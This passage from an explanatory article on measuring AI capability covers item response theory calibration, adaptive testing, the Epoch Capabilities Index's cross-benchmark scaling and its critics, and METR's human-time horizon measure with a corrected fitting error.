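So far we have taken the items' difficulties as given. Evaluators estimate them from a response matrix of earlier results, in a step called item calibration. They look for the abilities and difficulties that together make the whole matrix most probable. Takayama and Shimizu alternate between improving the abilities and improving the item values, holding the other set fixed each time, until the estimates converge.

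In the Rasch model, we can compare the difficulty of two items without knowing the models' abilities, because ability cancels out. Among models that passed exactly one of items A and B, the expected ratio of those that passed A to those that passed B is e raised to the power (b_B − b_A), where b_A and b_B are the items' difficulties. If 73 models passed only A and 27 passed only B, then B is harder by an estimated ln(73/27), or about one unit. Difficulty cancels in the same way when we compare abilities. *The Masked Advantage* (2026), a study of what language models know about different cultures, uses this to compare a model's abilities in two languages from its results on the same items.

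The formula uses only the difference between ability and difficulty, so adding 10 to every ability and every difficulty would not change any prediction. Evaluators therefore have to choose where zero lies, for instance at the average ability of the models in the calibration. In the two-parameter model, they also have to choose the size of the unit.

To score a new model, the evaluator keeps the item values fixed and repeats the calculation we made for five items. The model doesn't need to answer every question. In *Item Response Scaling Laws*, Truong, Tu and colleagues (2026) calibrated 37,682 questions from ten benchmarks, then estimated abilities from only 50 questions per benchmark. IRT also helps when a benchmark grows. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Data* describes LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark on which older models attempted 713 or 880 problems and newer ones attempted 1,055. The models'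 pass rates are not directly comparable, but the shared problems can be used to place the models on a common scale.

The standard error of 1.10 leaves out calibration error because it assumes that the difficulties are exact. Even in the ideal case, where 100 models attempt an item and we know that their abilities all equal its difficulty, the standard error of the difficulty is 0.2. With 40,000 test takers it would be 0.01, but there aren't 40,000 independent language models. Takayama and Shimizu point out that questioning the same model repeatedly reduces the noise in its answers without adding a test taker. Many models are also versions of one another, so 100 of them may provide only as much information as a far smaller number of independent models. Errors that vary from item to item partly cancel out over a long test. But if all the difficulties are 0.3 too high, the ability estimate will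 also be 0.3 too high, no matter how many items the model answers.

### What the formulas assume

All these calculations assume local independence, meaning that ability accounts for every association between results on different items. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) explains why this assumption can fail even when a language model answers each item in a new conversation, with no memory of the others. Two items may both depend on something besides the general ability, such as a particular rule of logic, and a model that hasn't learned the rule will tend to fail both. Ignoring such links makes the ability estimate, like a plain pass rate, look more precise than it is.

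The formulas above also assume that a single ability explains the results on all items. *Efficient Detection of Bad Benchmark Items with Novel Scalability Coefficients* (2026) suggests that this assumption may be more reasonable for language models than for people, because language models all learn mainly by predicting Internet text. The evidence is mixed. In Takayama and Shimizu's analysis of MMLU, one component accounted for 64% of the variation in results on high-school psychology and was almost thirteen times as large as the next. In abstract algebra, the largest component accounted for 26% and was only 1.7 times as large as the next. Takayama and Shimizu call these checks exploratory, partly because most of their data came from one source. Hofmann and colleagues found that using a separate ability for each of six benchmarks worked better than using a single ability across all six or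 several abilities at once.

Finally, each item must behave the same way for every model. Sühr and colleagues require this property, called measurement invariance, of personality tests. It fails if one model has seen the answer to an item during training, because the item is then easy for that model and hard for the others. It can also fail if evaluators run the test differently. Takayama and Shimizu compared 22 models that appear on two public leaderboards with the same MMLU questions, and found that one leaderboard tended to give them higher ability estimates. That leaderboard recorded whether a model's chosen answer was correct, while the other recorded the probability that the model gave to the correct option. A model that always gives the correct option a probability of 60% and chooses the most likely option averages 1 by the first method and 0.6 by the second. Converting the probabilities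 into choices brought the average results much closer, but differences remained for particular models and subjects.

### Choosing the items for each model

An item is most informative about a model's ability when the model has about a 50% chance of passing it, so weak and strong models need different tests. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) used the two-parameter model to select the more informative half of a mathematics benchmark, once for models with ability −1 and once for models with ability 1. Only about 23% of the items selected at least once were selected both times.

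Adaptive testing chooses items during the test. After each answer, the software updates the ability estimate, finds the unused item with the most information at that ability, and gives it to the model. The test ends after a set number of items or when the standard error is small enough.

Hofmann and colleagues tested this approach, which they call Fluid Benchmarking, on six language models. They evaluated 61 to 94 saved copies of each model, taken at different stages of training, on six benchmarks, using item values calibrated on 102 other models. To check whether the estimates were informative beyond the benchmark that produced them, they used a model's result on one benchmark to predict its rank on another that is meant to test the same capability. The table shows how many places the predicted rank was from the actual rank, on average.

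| Items per benchmark | Random items, plain accuracy | Random items, IRT ability | Adaptive items, IRT ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20.0 | 14.1 | 10.1 |
| 50 | 15.2 | 11.1 | 8.8 |
| 500 | 9.1 | 8.4 | 8.3 |

Most of the improvement came from replacing accuracy with estimated ability, and adaptive selection added much less once the test was long. Selection mattered more for stability. With 500 items, IRT estimates from random items fluctuated slightly more between stages of training than accuracy did (10.9 against 10.2), but adaptive selection cut the figure to 4.9. Adaptive selection also avoided faulty items, because these tend to have low discrimination. Adaptive tests of 100 MMLU questions contained about one mislabelled question per hundred tests, compared with 75 per hundred for random tests of the same length.

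In *Leveraging Computerized Adaptive Testing for Cost-effective Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Zheng, Jiang and colleagues (2026) used the answers of more than 40,000 students to estimate the difficulty of 2,815 multiple-choice questions from a Chinese national test of medical students. Each of 38 language models answered all the questions and also took an adaptive test, which needed 37 questions on average. The ability estimates from the adaptive test and the full set of questions had a correlation of 0.988.

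An adaptive test takes more questions when the question bank has none hard enough for the model. GPT-3.5 Turbo, with an ability of 0.25, needed 23 questions. OpenAI's o1, the strongest model in the study, needed 73, because its ability of 2.25 was well above the hardest question's difficulty of 1.44. It was more likely than not to pass even that question, and it passed 90% of the questions it received.

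The short tests put all 38 models in exactly the same order as the full bank, which looks too good. Zheng and colleagues attribute the match to clear gaps between the models, but the full-bank estimates for several neighbouring models differ by 0.01 or less, while the short tests have a standard error of about 0.3. Errors of that size should have swapped at least some neighbours.

Adaptive tests also change what a raw score means. *Efficient Benchmarking in Production* (2026) notes that the pass rate on the selected items may differ from the pass rate on the whole benchmark. If the selection works well, strong and weak models may both pass about half of their items, and only the ability estimates will show the difference. *Are We Testing Too Much?* (2026), a survey of shorter benchmarks, notes that results are harder to compare and reproduce when each model gets a different sequence of items.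 An alternative is to give every model the same informative subset. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) considers both methods for safety tests and predicts that a fixed subset will be less accurate for some models, because it will include items that reveal little about them.

### Does the estimate depend on which other models took the test?

Voudouris and colleagues object that IRT estimates of a model's ability change when evaluators add stronger models to the sample or remove weaker ones. A model's capability shouldn't depend on which other models the evaluator tests, just as a wine glass doesn't become more fragile when someone tests another glass.

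Some of these changes are harmless. Suppose three models have abilities of −1, 0 and 1, on a scale whose zero is their average. If a fourth model arrives with an ability of 4 and the evaluator moves zero to the new average, the three original estimates all fall by one unit. The item difficulties also fall by one, so every comparison and predicted pass rate stays the same. Other harmless changes occur because more results improve the estimates of the difficulties, just as a poll becomes more accurate when more people answer.

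The objection is much stronger when different items are hard for the new models. For example, one item might require a long calculation and another an obscure fact. If three times as many older models pass only the fact item as pass only the calculation item, the calculation item is harder for them by ln 3, or about 1.1 units. Newer models might calculate well, reversing the ratio. If each group contributes the same number of models that pass only one item, calibrating on both groups together will give the items equal difficulty, which is wrong for both groups. Moving the zero point of the scale cannot correct this. The cancellation of ability, which made calibration seem independent of the sample, therefore works only if the Rasch model holds for every AI model in the sample.

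The usual remedy is to fix the scale with anchor items, whose difficulties stay the same from one calibration to the next. A new model's estimate then depends only on its own answers and those fixed values, so adding other models later doesn't change it. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) builds a set of anchor items from the results of a reference panel of models and places new items on the same scale. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* connects separately calibrated groups of items through the models that answered all of them. Such connections are easier to make with language models than with people, because models don't get tired and can answer every item. Students' answers define Zheng and colleagues' scale, so it doesn't depend on other AI models. However, they have to assume that the items' relative difficulties are the same for language models as for students.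 They interpret the result only as an index of performance on this question bank, not as a human-like trait.

A fixed scale eventually becomes too short to measure stronger models. Hofmann and colleagues explain that all items that no calibration model solved receive the same maximum difficulty, so a new model that solves some of them gets no extra credit for solving the hardest. They recommend recalibrating regularly, but this brings back the changes that anchors were meant to prevent. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* instead generates new items near the limit of the new model's ability and adds them to the existing scale. This still requires the old anchors to work the same way for the new model.

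Evaluators can check this with the same results. They estimate the difficulties separately for two groups of models, align the two scales, and look for items whose difficulties still differ. In the example above, the calculation and the fact would both stand out if the test had enough other items that behaved alike in the two groups. But evaluators need trustworthy anchors to align the scales, and they can't tell which anchors are trustworthy until the scales are aligned. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) acknowledges this circularity in its own method, which selects anchor prompts from the data it analyses. It tests the method on simulated data in which up to half of the prompts behave differently across languages, and counts how many of these the method mistakenly selects as anchors. Such a simulation can show how often the method fails under stated conditions,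 but not whether real prompts meet those conditions.

### Is difficulty defined in a circle?

Voudouris and colleagues also find that most applications of IRT to AI use the circular reasoning they warn against, because they infer difficulty only from models' failures. They conclude that such estimates are useful for comparing models but don't measure capabilities.

The Rasch model estimates ability and difficulty from the same results, but those results can still contradict it. When 100 models answer 1,000 items, it has only 1,099 adjustable numbers to fit 100,000 results. If different items were hard for each model, no choice of those numbers would predict the results well. A good fit therefore shows that items hard for one model tend to be hard for others, but it doesn't explain why an item is hard. *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* (2026) warns that an estimated difficulty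 can also reflect how strict the grading is, how familiar the task is, or whether the task is feasible. For example, a task would look extremely hard if a broken grader rejected every solution.

Voudouris and colleagues propose tying difficulty to features of the task, which would avoid the circularity of estimating difficulty and ability from the same results. They accept that IRT allows this, and they mention the linear logistic test model, which calculates an item's difficulty from its features. For arithmetic, the formula might be b = 0.5 × (number of steps) − 2. An eight-step problem would then have a difficulty of 2, and an evaluator could write a six-step problem with a difficulty of 1 before testing any model on it. The value of 0.5 would still come from models' results, but results from new problems and new models could show that extra steps don't make problems harder. METR, an organisation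 that evaluates AI models, measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes skilled people.

Other researchers let software find the relevant features. *Agent psychometrics* (2026) predicts the difficulty of programming tasks from their features, without results from models on those tasks. This is useful for new tasks, but a method trained on earlier IRT difficulties also picks up the peculiarities of the models used to estimate them. It may also learn little about why tasks are hard. *Messier* (2026) tried to predict the difficulty of 9,299 tasks from their descriptions and related information. Its accuracy score was 0.508, compared with 0.465 for guessing the average difficulty of the benchmark each task came from. Results within a benchmark were more encouraging. Predictions from the task instructions alone scored 0.263, compared with −0.081 for the same kind of guess. The descriptions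 contain some information about what makes a task hard, but far too little to replace testing models on it.

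## How different benchmarks are put on one scale

Most benchmarks become too easy for new models within a few years, so old and new models often have few tests in common. GPT-4, released in March 2023, scored 92% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. GPT-5, released in August 2025, scored 25% on FrontierMath, whose problems are far harder. The data that Epoch AI published with an early version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) include no FrontierMath score for GPT-4 and no GSM8K score for GPT-5. They do include scores for both models on OTIS Mock AIME, a test in the style of a mathematics competition, where GPT-4 scored 1% and GPT-5 scored 87%. GPT-5 is clearly better, but it's hard to say by how much because GPT-4's score is so close to zero.

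The ECI places such models on one scale by using the results of many models on many benchmarks at once. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) sets out the method. Google DeepMind, which develops some of the models on the scale, funded the paper, and two of the company's researchers co-wrote it. Epoch AI's *Overview* describes the index itself as an independent product.

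### A whole benchmark as one item

The method rests on one formula:

score(m, b) = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b))

The left side is the score that model m should get on benchmark b. C_m is the model's capability, D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, and α_b (alpha) is the benchmark's slope. This is the two-parameter formula of item response theory, with a whole benchmark in place of a single item. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%.

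A benchmark whose questions vary widely in difficulty has a shallow slope, because better models gain points on it gradually. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks with the same difficulty (145.4 on the index) but different slopes. On WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks with a slope of 0.08, a model needs about 35 more index points to go from an expected score of 20% to one of 80%. On ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles with a slope of 0.21, it needs only about 13. ARC-AGI therefore separates models near that difficulty more sharply, while WeirdML can still distinguish models well above or below it.

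Ho and colleagues use average scores because results on individual questions aren't available for many benchmarks. In their fit, each score counts once, whether it averages 16,000 questions, as MMLU's does, or a few dozen. They point out that splitting a benchmark into two similar halves would make its results count twice, although no question had changed.

### Linking through shared models

Suppose that every slope is 1, and that model A scores 88% on an easy benchmark and 12% on a hard one. Since σ(2) is 0.88 and σ(−2) is 0.12, A's capability is about 2 units above the easy benchmark's difficulty and 2 units below the hard one's. The hard benchmark is therefore about 4 units harder. Model B has taken only the hard benchmark and scored 50%, so its capability equals that benchmark's difficulty, which is about 2 units above A's capability. We can predict that B would score about 98% on the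 easy benchmark, since σ(4) is 0.98.

A is the only link between the two benchmarks here, so any error in its scores affects the comparison with B. If a badly configured harness lowered A's score on the hard benchmark, and the score should have been 27%, the benchmarks are only 3 units apart and B is only 1 unit above A.

Scores near 0% or 100% are especially poor for linking benchmarks. A rise from 1% to 2% moves a model up the scale by 0.7 units, while a rise from 50% to 51% moves it by 0.04, so one lucky answer can greatly change the position of a model that scores near 0%. Ho and colleagues think they have probably overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because few models do well on them and most of the scores lie near 0%, where the curve is flat.

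Linking is harder when the slopes are unknown. If the hard benchmark had a slope of 2, A's original 12% would put it only 1 unit below that benchmark, and B would again be 1 unit above A. The correct slope can't be determined from a single shared model, so the fit needs several shared models at different levels of capability. To get enough overlap, Ho and colleagues included only models with scores on at least four benchmarks.

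That left 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations. They estimated all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together by least squares. The software starts with every capability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1, then adjusts them to minimize the sum of the squared differences between predicted and actual scores, plus a mild penalty on extreme values. The fit doesn't use release dates or the amount of computation used in training, so the formula doesn't force newer models to have higher capability estimates.

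### Choosing the zero and the unit

As with a single test, the scores don't determine where the scale's zero is. They don't determine its unit either, because doubling every capability and difficulty while halving every slope leaves all the predictions unchanged. Ho and colleagues therefore set both by giving WinoGrande, an older benchmark of commonsense questions, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On that scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60, Claude 3.5 Sonnet (the June 2024 version) has 1.81, and GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting has 2.65.

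The published index instead uses two AI models as its anchors, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet set at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Converting the paper's figures to this scale turns a gap of 0.84 units into 20 points and puts GPT-4 at 125, close to its score of 125.7 in the early version of the index. The anchor values are arbitrary, and 30 and 50 would have worked just as well, so GPT-5's 15% higher score doesn't mean it is 15% more capable than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Epoch AI warns that absolute values are meaningless and that only comparisons between models are informative.

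The current index covers 264 models and 59 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*. Epoch AI now requires each model to have scores between 10% and 90%, where they are most informative, on at least four benchmarks. It has also replaced least squares with a Bayesian fit, which produces many plausible sets of values for the models and benchmarks. The index reports each model's mean and a 90% interval. The two anchor models have no interval, because Epoch rescales every plausible set to put them at exactly 130 and 150. Uncertainty about the anchors is instead included in the other models' intervals.

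Before fitting, Epoch AI rescales each benchmark so that random guessing counts as 0 and the best achievable score as 1. On a test with four options per question, a score of 62.5% becomes 0.5. The first version of FrontierMath had errors in 43% of the problems in its three easier tiers, which puts the best achievable score there at 57%, so a raw score of 28.5% would also become 0.5. Epoch AI then takes each model's best result on each benchmark across settings such as thinking effort. This is meant to capture the upper end of what the model can do, but it gives models tested in more settings more chances of a lucky high score.

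Two indexes with the same anchors can still give the same model different scores. *A Four Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), from the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, describes an independent rebuild of Epoch's index that also sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, but its values for the leading models differ from Epoch's. The rebuild uses a different set of benchmarks, treats each thinking-effort setting as a separate test taker, and includes results from people.

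### Why a value can change without new tests

Epoch fits all the values jointly, so a new result for one model can change the estimate for another. In the linking example, let the easy benchmark have difficulty 0. Model A is then at 2, and the hard benchmark and model B are both at 4. Suppose a third model takes both benchmarks and scores 88% on the easy one and 27% on the hard one. Its results suggest that the benchmarks are 3 units apart, while A's suggest 4. The best fit lies in between, so the hard benchmark's estimated difficulty drops below 4. B's estimated capability drops with it, even though B wasn't retested, because B scored its 50% on a benchmark that is now estimated to be easier.

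A new estimate of an anchor model's capability can also change other models' scores. Suppose a model has a capability of 3.20 on the paper's scale, which converts to about 163 on the index. If new results raised GPT-5's capability from 2.65 to 2.70, GPT-5 would stay at 150 by definition, and the other model would fall to about 161. Epoch AI tells users to expect slight shifts of this kind.

### What one number leaves out

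Ho and colleagues' predictions had an average R-squared, the share of the variation in scores they account for, of 0.71 on benchmarks with more than 25 scores and 0.81 on those with more than 40. One number per model therefore captures most of the differences between models on these benchmarks. However, Ho and colleagues tested the predictions on the same scores they had used for the fit, which is an easier test than predicting new ones.

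The residuals, the differences between actual and predicted scores, show where a single capability number predicts poorly. On SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which tests whether models can tell where a photograph was taken, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. Ho and colleagues see this as weak evidence that Anthropic focuses more on code and Google DeepMind more on images. The four-axis rebuild, which gives each model four capabilities instead of one, predicts left-out scores better than its single-axis version.

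A residual doesn't show why a model did well. In Epoch's early data, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and Falcon-180B have almost the same ECI, 113.6 and 114.0, but they scored 84% and 54% on GSM8K. The Qwen model may be unusually good at school mathematics for its general level, or its developers may have trained it on problems very similar to GSM8K's. In the second case, the inflated score would also raise its ECI. Epoch AI accepts that the index overestimates models whose developers optimise for particular benchmarks. It says there is some evidence that developers of open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, do this more aggressively, so the gap between these and proprietary models may be larger than the index shows.

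Ho and colleagues looked for signs of such optimisation across the whole dataset. They counted a benchmark as "optimized-for" if at least one of eight major developers had publicly reported a result on it. They used only benchmarks from 2024 or later, so that the two groups would be similarly difficult, and estimated capabilities once from nine optimised-for benchmarks and once from ten others. The estimates from the optimised-for benchmarks were 0.12 units higher, equal to between two and three months of progress at the rate of 0.55 units a year they found for leading models. When they split the benchmarks at random many times, gaps of this size were not unusual (the average p-value was 0.22).

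This is only partly reassuring, because with 19 benchmarks the test could easily miss a moderate effect. It also averages over all the models, so a few heavily optimised ones would barely affect the result. And whether a developer reports a benchmark is an imperfect guide to whether it trained for that benchmark.

Selective reporting is a separate problem, which arises because real scores scatter around the formula's predictions. If the formula predicted every score exactly, any selection of scores would give the same capability estimate. Suppose two benchmarks each have difficulty 0 and slope 1, and a model scores 60% on one and 40% on the other. The capability estimate from both scores is 0. If the developer publishes only the higher score, the estimate rises to 0.4.

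Epoch replies that it runs some benchmarks itself and takes others from independent leaderboards, which publish results even when they are unfavorable to the developer. Only 14 of the 59 current benchmarks rely on scores reported by developers, and most of these are older tests such as GSM8K and MMLU. Selective reporting should therefore distort the early part of the scale most, although the joint fit can spread some of the error to newer models' scores.

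### The match with time horizon

Ho and colleagues also compared their capability estimates with METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model should complete with a stated probability, measured by how long the task takes skilled people. They fitted a straight line between capability and the logarithm of the time horizon using about 60% of the models in METR's data. On the other 40%, the R-squared was 0.85. When individual benchmark scores were used instead, the median R-squared was 0.62 across the 18 benchmarks with enough data. FrontierMath reached 0.97, but with only about ten models, a high figure is easy to get by chance.

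The match shows that the index captures more than performance on the benchmarks that went into it. Epoch's staff confirmed in replies to readers of the launch announcement, *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, that METR's tasks were not among its inputs. But newer models tend to be better at almost everything, so any two measures of AI progress will correlate over a few years. A more demanding test would be whether the index predicts differences in time horizon among models released at about the same time. Epoch has since added METR's time horizons to the index's inputs, so repeating the comparison with the current version would partly compare time horizons with themselves.

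### Do equal steps mean equal gains?

Epoch AI describes the ECI as linear, so that in theory a rise from 100 to 110 should be as "impressive" as one from 140 to 150. In the ECI's formula, equal steps multiply a model's odds on a given benchmark (its expected score divided by the share it is expected to miss) by the same factor, wherever the model starts. Ten points multiply the odds by about 8 on ARC-AGI and about 2.2 on WeirdML. It is harder to say whether equal steps are also equal gains in capability.

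Lewis (2026), in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, argues that the intervals on the scale come from the choice of curve. On the logistic curve, a rise from 50% to 73% and a rise from 88% to 95% are each roughly one unit. Ho and colleagues also tried a straight line that stops at 0% and 100%, which makes the first rise more than three times as large as the second. Both versions fit the scores about equally well, with an R-squared of 0.864 for the logistic curve and 0.868 for the line, so the data don't show which intervals are right.

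Lewis considers this a relatively minor problem, because changing the curve would mostly alter small details. Even replacing each model's ECI with its rank gives a very similar picture, with a correlation of about 0.97. He worries more about the assumption that every benchmark's curve has the same shape, differing only in position and steepness. If we squared the capabilities and difficulties, models at 1, 2 and 3 would move to 1, 4 and 9. We could still predict exactly the same scores by bending each benchmark's curve to match, but the gaps between the models would change from 1 and 1 to 3 and 5. Only the assumption of identical shapes rules this out, and Lewis sees no good reason to expect such different benchmarks to share a shape. Without that assumption, the scores determine the order of the models but not the distances between them.

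Education researchers have a similar problem with vertical scaling, in which they link tests for different school years to follow children's progress. Lewis notes that some methods make progress appear to speed up with age and others make it appear to slow down, with little evidence to settle which is right. The ECI links benchmarks using much less data than is available for human tests, which may have hundreds of items and thousands of test takers per item.

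Stretching the scale doesn't change how the index ranks models or predicts benchmark scores, but it matters a great deal for claims about the pace of progress. Ho and colleagues found that the capabilities of leading models rose by 0.35 units a year before April 2024 and by 0.69 afterwards. Lewis suggests that new benchmarks may explain some of the acceleration. Many tests of mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning appeared from 2024 onwards, at about the same time as models trained to reason at length, which are well suited to such tests. Benchmarks released since then have slopes about 1.5 times as steep, on average, as older ones. He says this is far from conclusive, because real acceleration could produce the same pattern. The original finding is also uncertain because, when Ho and colleagues ran their detection method on simulated data with no acceleration, it detected one 38% of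 the time on average.

People's impressions don't support equal steps either. When Ho and colleagues included models from before 2023, the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 was about 0.6 units and the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 was about 1.0, yet many people had found the first more impressive. Ho and colleagues suggest that the many releases between GPT-4 and GPT-5 may have made the second change feel gradual, or that sparse data made the older estimates unreliable. Lewis attributes the mismatch to the intervals never having been tied to how impressive a model is. Epoch uses impressiveness to explain what "linear" means, so the mismatch is evidence against its claim, though only weak evidence if the estimate for GPT-3 is poor.

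Time horizon measures capability in hours instead of ECI points. On Ho and colleagues' fitted line, the time horizon doubles with every 0.19 units of capability, or about 4.5 ECI points. Epoch's estimate at launch was about 5 points. If equal steps on the ECI are equal gains, a model that moves from one-hour to two-hour tasks gains as much as one that moves from ten-hour to twenty-hour tasks, but if an hour is the right unit, it gains only a tenth as much. The correlation between the two measures is the same in either case, so the choice of unit depends on what a task's length shows about its difficulty.

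## How human working time is used as a scale for AI ability

While the ECI's units are arbitrary, METR expresses a model's ability in a familiar unit, human working time. A model with a 50% time horizon of two hours should succeed about half the time at tasks that take a skilled person two hours. The horizon doesn't depend on how long the model takes. Models are usually several times faster than people at the tasks they complete, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean a model can work alone for two hours.

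METR introduced the measure in March 2025 with a chart of time horizon against release date. On that chart, the horizons of leading models doubled about every seven months from 2019 onwards. The statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026) point out in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that the calculation doesn't use release dates, so the exponential growth comes from the results rather than the method.

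### From timed tasks to a horizon

In January 2026, METR (2026) released version 1.1 of its test suite. It has 228 tasks in 79 families of similar tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person about a second, and none takes more than 30 hours. Software marks each attempt as a pass or a fail.

To find out how long a task takes, METR pays professionals to do it as quickly as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the AI models. The professionals have about five years of relevant experience on average, according to METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR then takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. If one person needs an hour and another needs four, the geometric mean is √(1 × 4), or two hours, while the ordinary average would be two and a half. For the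 29% of tasks without usable times, often because too few people succeeded, METR relies on an expert's estimate.

Each AI model attempts each task several times, typically eight. METR then fits a curve to each model's results separately:

p = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here p is the model's chance of passing a task, t is the task's human time, and σ is the logistic function used in IRT. The fit finds the values of h and β (beta) that make the model's passes and failures most probable. When t equals h, the chance of passing is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. The slope, β, determines how quickly the chance of passing falls as tasks get longer. METR weights each task by one divided by the square root of the number of tasks in its family, so a family of nine tasks has three times the influence of a family of one, instead of nine times.

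Rearranging the formula gives the horizon for any success rate p:

H(p) = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

For 50%, the bracket equals 1 and the horizon is h. For 80%, the bracket equals 1/4, so the horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β).

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, has a 50% horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes. The 50% horizon is about ten times the 80% horizon, so the slope β is ln 4 / ln(719/70), or about 0.6. With this slope, each doubling of a task's length cuts the odds of success by about a third. With a slope of 1, the curve would be steeper and the 80% horizon would be a quarter of the 50% horizon, or about three hours.

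METR calculates the uncertainty with a bootstrap, which imitates drawing a new set of tasks. The software picks task families at random from the existing ones, so some appear more than once and others not at all. It does the same with the tasks within each family and the attempts at each task, then fits the curve again. After many repetitions, the middle 95% of the resulting horizons form the interval. The sampling starts with families because a model that fails one task will often fail similar ones. Lee (2026) reports in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours, and quotes David Rein of METR describing the measurement as "extremely noisy."

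### What an outside measure of difficulty adds

METR bases task difficulty on how long people take instead of on models' failures, which avoids the circularity that Voudouris and colleagues find in most uses of IRT. Each model's horizon depends only on its own results and the human times, so testing a new model doesn't change the other horizons. In the ECI, a new result can shift the whole scale.

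Human times also distinguish between tasks that no model can do yet. IRT calibrated on models' results gives all such tasks the same maximum difficulty, but on METR's scale a twenty-hour task is harder than a ten-hour task even if every model fails both.

Because the difficulties come from human working time and not from AI results, they can be wrong. Nguyen and Fithian note that when METR tried its method on video-understanding tasks, human time had little correlation with AI success. On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, OpenAI found that the price of a job didn't correlate with success either, although price should roughly follow the hours of work. One of the original paper's main authors mentions this result in a January 2026 METR note on the method's limitations, and still doesn't know the reason for it. On METR's own software tasks, human time predicts success well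 overall.

Human time is a proxy for whatever makes a task long, such as the number of steps or the amount of code to understand, and those features are what cause a model to fail. Two tasks that would each take a person ten hours can be long for quite different reasons, yet METR's formula gives a model the same chance of success at both.

A model's chance of success can vary widely among tasks that take people about the same time. GPT-5's 50% time horizon was about two hours and 17 minutes in METR's first suite. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always passed about a third, always failed about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it had had an even chance at each of these tasks, eight attempts at one task would all have ended the same way less than 1% of the time. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across 26 models. All of a model's attempts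 at a task agreed in 83% of cases, compared with the roughly 60% expected if the attempts were independent. A model's result on a task therefore depends heavily on features that human time doesn't measure, and eight attempts at one task are much less informative than one attempt at each of eight tasks.

### Does difficulty rise steadily with human time?

METR's curve assumes that every doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian dropped this assumption. They estimated a flexible curve, f, that converts human time into difficulty and is the same for all models:

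log odds of success = α − β × f(log₂ t)

Here α (alpha) is the model's ability, and β is now a single slope that all models share. METR assumes that f is a straight line. The fitted f is close to a straight line except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it is nearly flat, so half-hour tasks are barely harder for AI models than two-minute tasks.

An increase in horizon from 3 to 30 minutes therefore reflects a much smaller gain in ability than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold and look the same on METR's chart. This is relevant to the dispute about equal steps on the ECI because it shows that even a scale with familiar units can overstate some gains and understate others. Horizons are also hard to estimate for models in the flat region, because a small difference in ability there produces a large difference in horizon.

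Nguyen and Fithian tested their version by predicting results on task families they had left out of the fit. It did better than the straight line on all 12 measures. Most of the improvement came from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. For some of these models, the new estimates were outside METR's original 95% intervals. The leading models of 2026 have horizons far above this range.

Nguyen and Fithian also plotted the abilities, α, directly. After rescaling, the abilities were almost identical to the horizons from the straight-line method, and matched them more closely than Nguyen and Fithian's own horizons did. METR may therefore be estimating some general ability at software tasks quite accurately but converting it into minutes inaccurately for some models. An instrumentalist could keep the rankings and the trend and give up the minutes, but the minutes are the main reason to prefer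 this measure to the ECI.

### A mistake that raised the strongest models' horizons

On 3 March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its software, which it explained later that month in a note on how much its results depend on statistical choices. The software was supposed to find the h and β that maximise L, the logarithm of the probability of the model's results, but it maximised 10 × L − β² instead. The β² term penalises steep slopes. Statisticians use such penalties, called regularisation, to keep estimates from becoming extreme, but here the penalty made every curve slightly too shallow. METR has since replaced the 10 with 100,000, which makes the penalty negligible.

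Flattening the curve raises a strong model's 50% horizon and lowers a weak model's. Suppose a strong model passes 80% of one-hour tasks and usually passes most of the others. With a slope of 0.60, its 50% horizon, the task length at which its success rate falls to 50%, is about 10.1 hours. With a slope of 0.55, the horizon rises to 12.4 hours. For a weak model that passes only 20% of one-hour tasks, the same change in slope lowers the horizon from 6.0 to 4.8 minutes.

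The tasks, the human times and the models' answers stayed the same, but the correction lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and affected those of older models less. The penalty had also made most 80% horizons too short.

### Where the tasks run out

A small change in slope matters so much because METR has hardly any tasks that the strongest models usually fail. The curve for Opus 4.6 predicts a 37% success rate on 30-hour tasks, and the suite contains nothing longer. The predicted rate doesn't fall to 20% until about 123 hours. The results therefore test the curve fairly well for tasks shorter than the model's horizon, but its shape for longer tasks comes almost entirely from the assumption that it is logistic. The suite had plenty of tasks both shorter and longer than GPT-4's horizon, which was about four minutes.

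METR showed that better results can lower a model's estimated time horizon. When it altered the results for Opus 4.6 so that the model passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, the estimate fell from 12 hours to 9.

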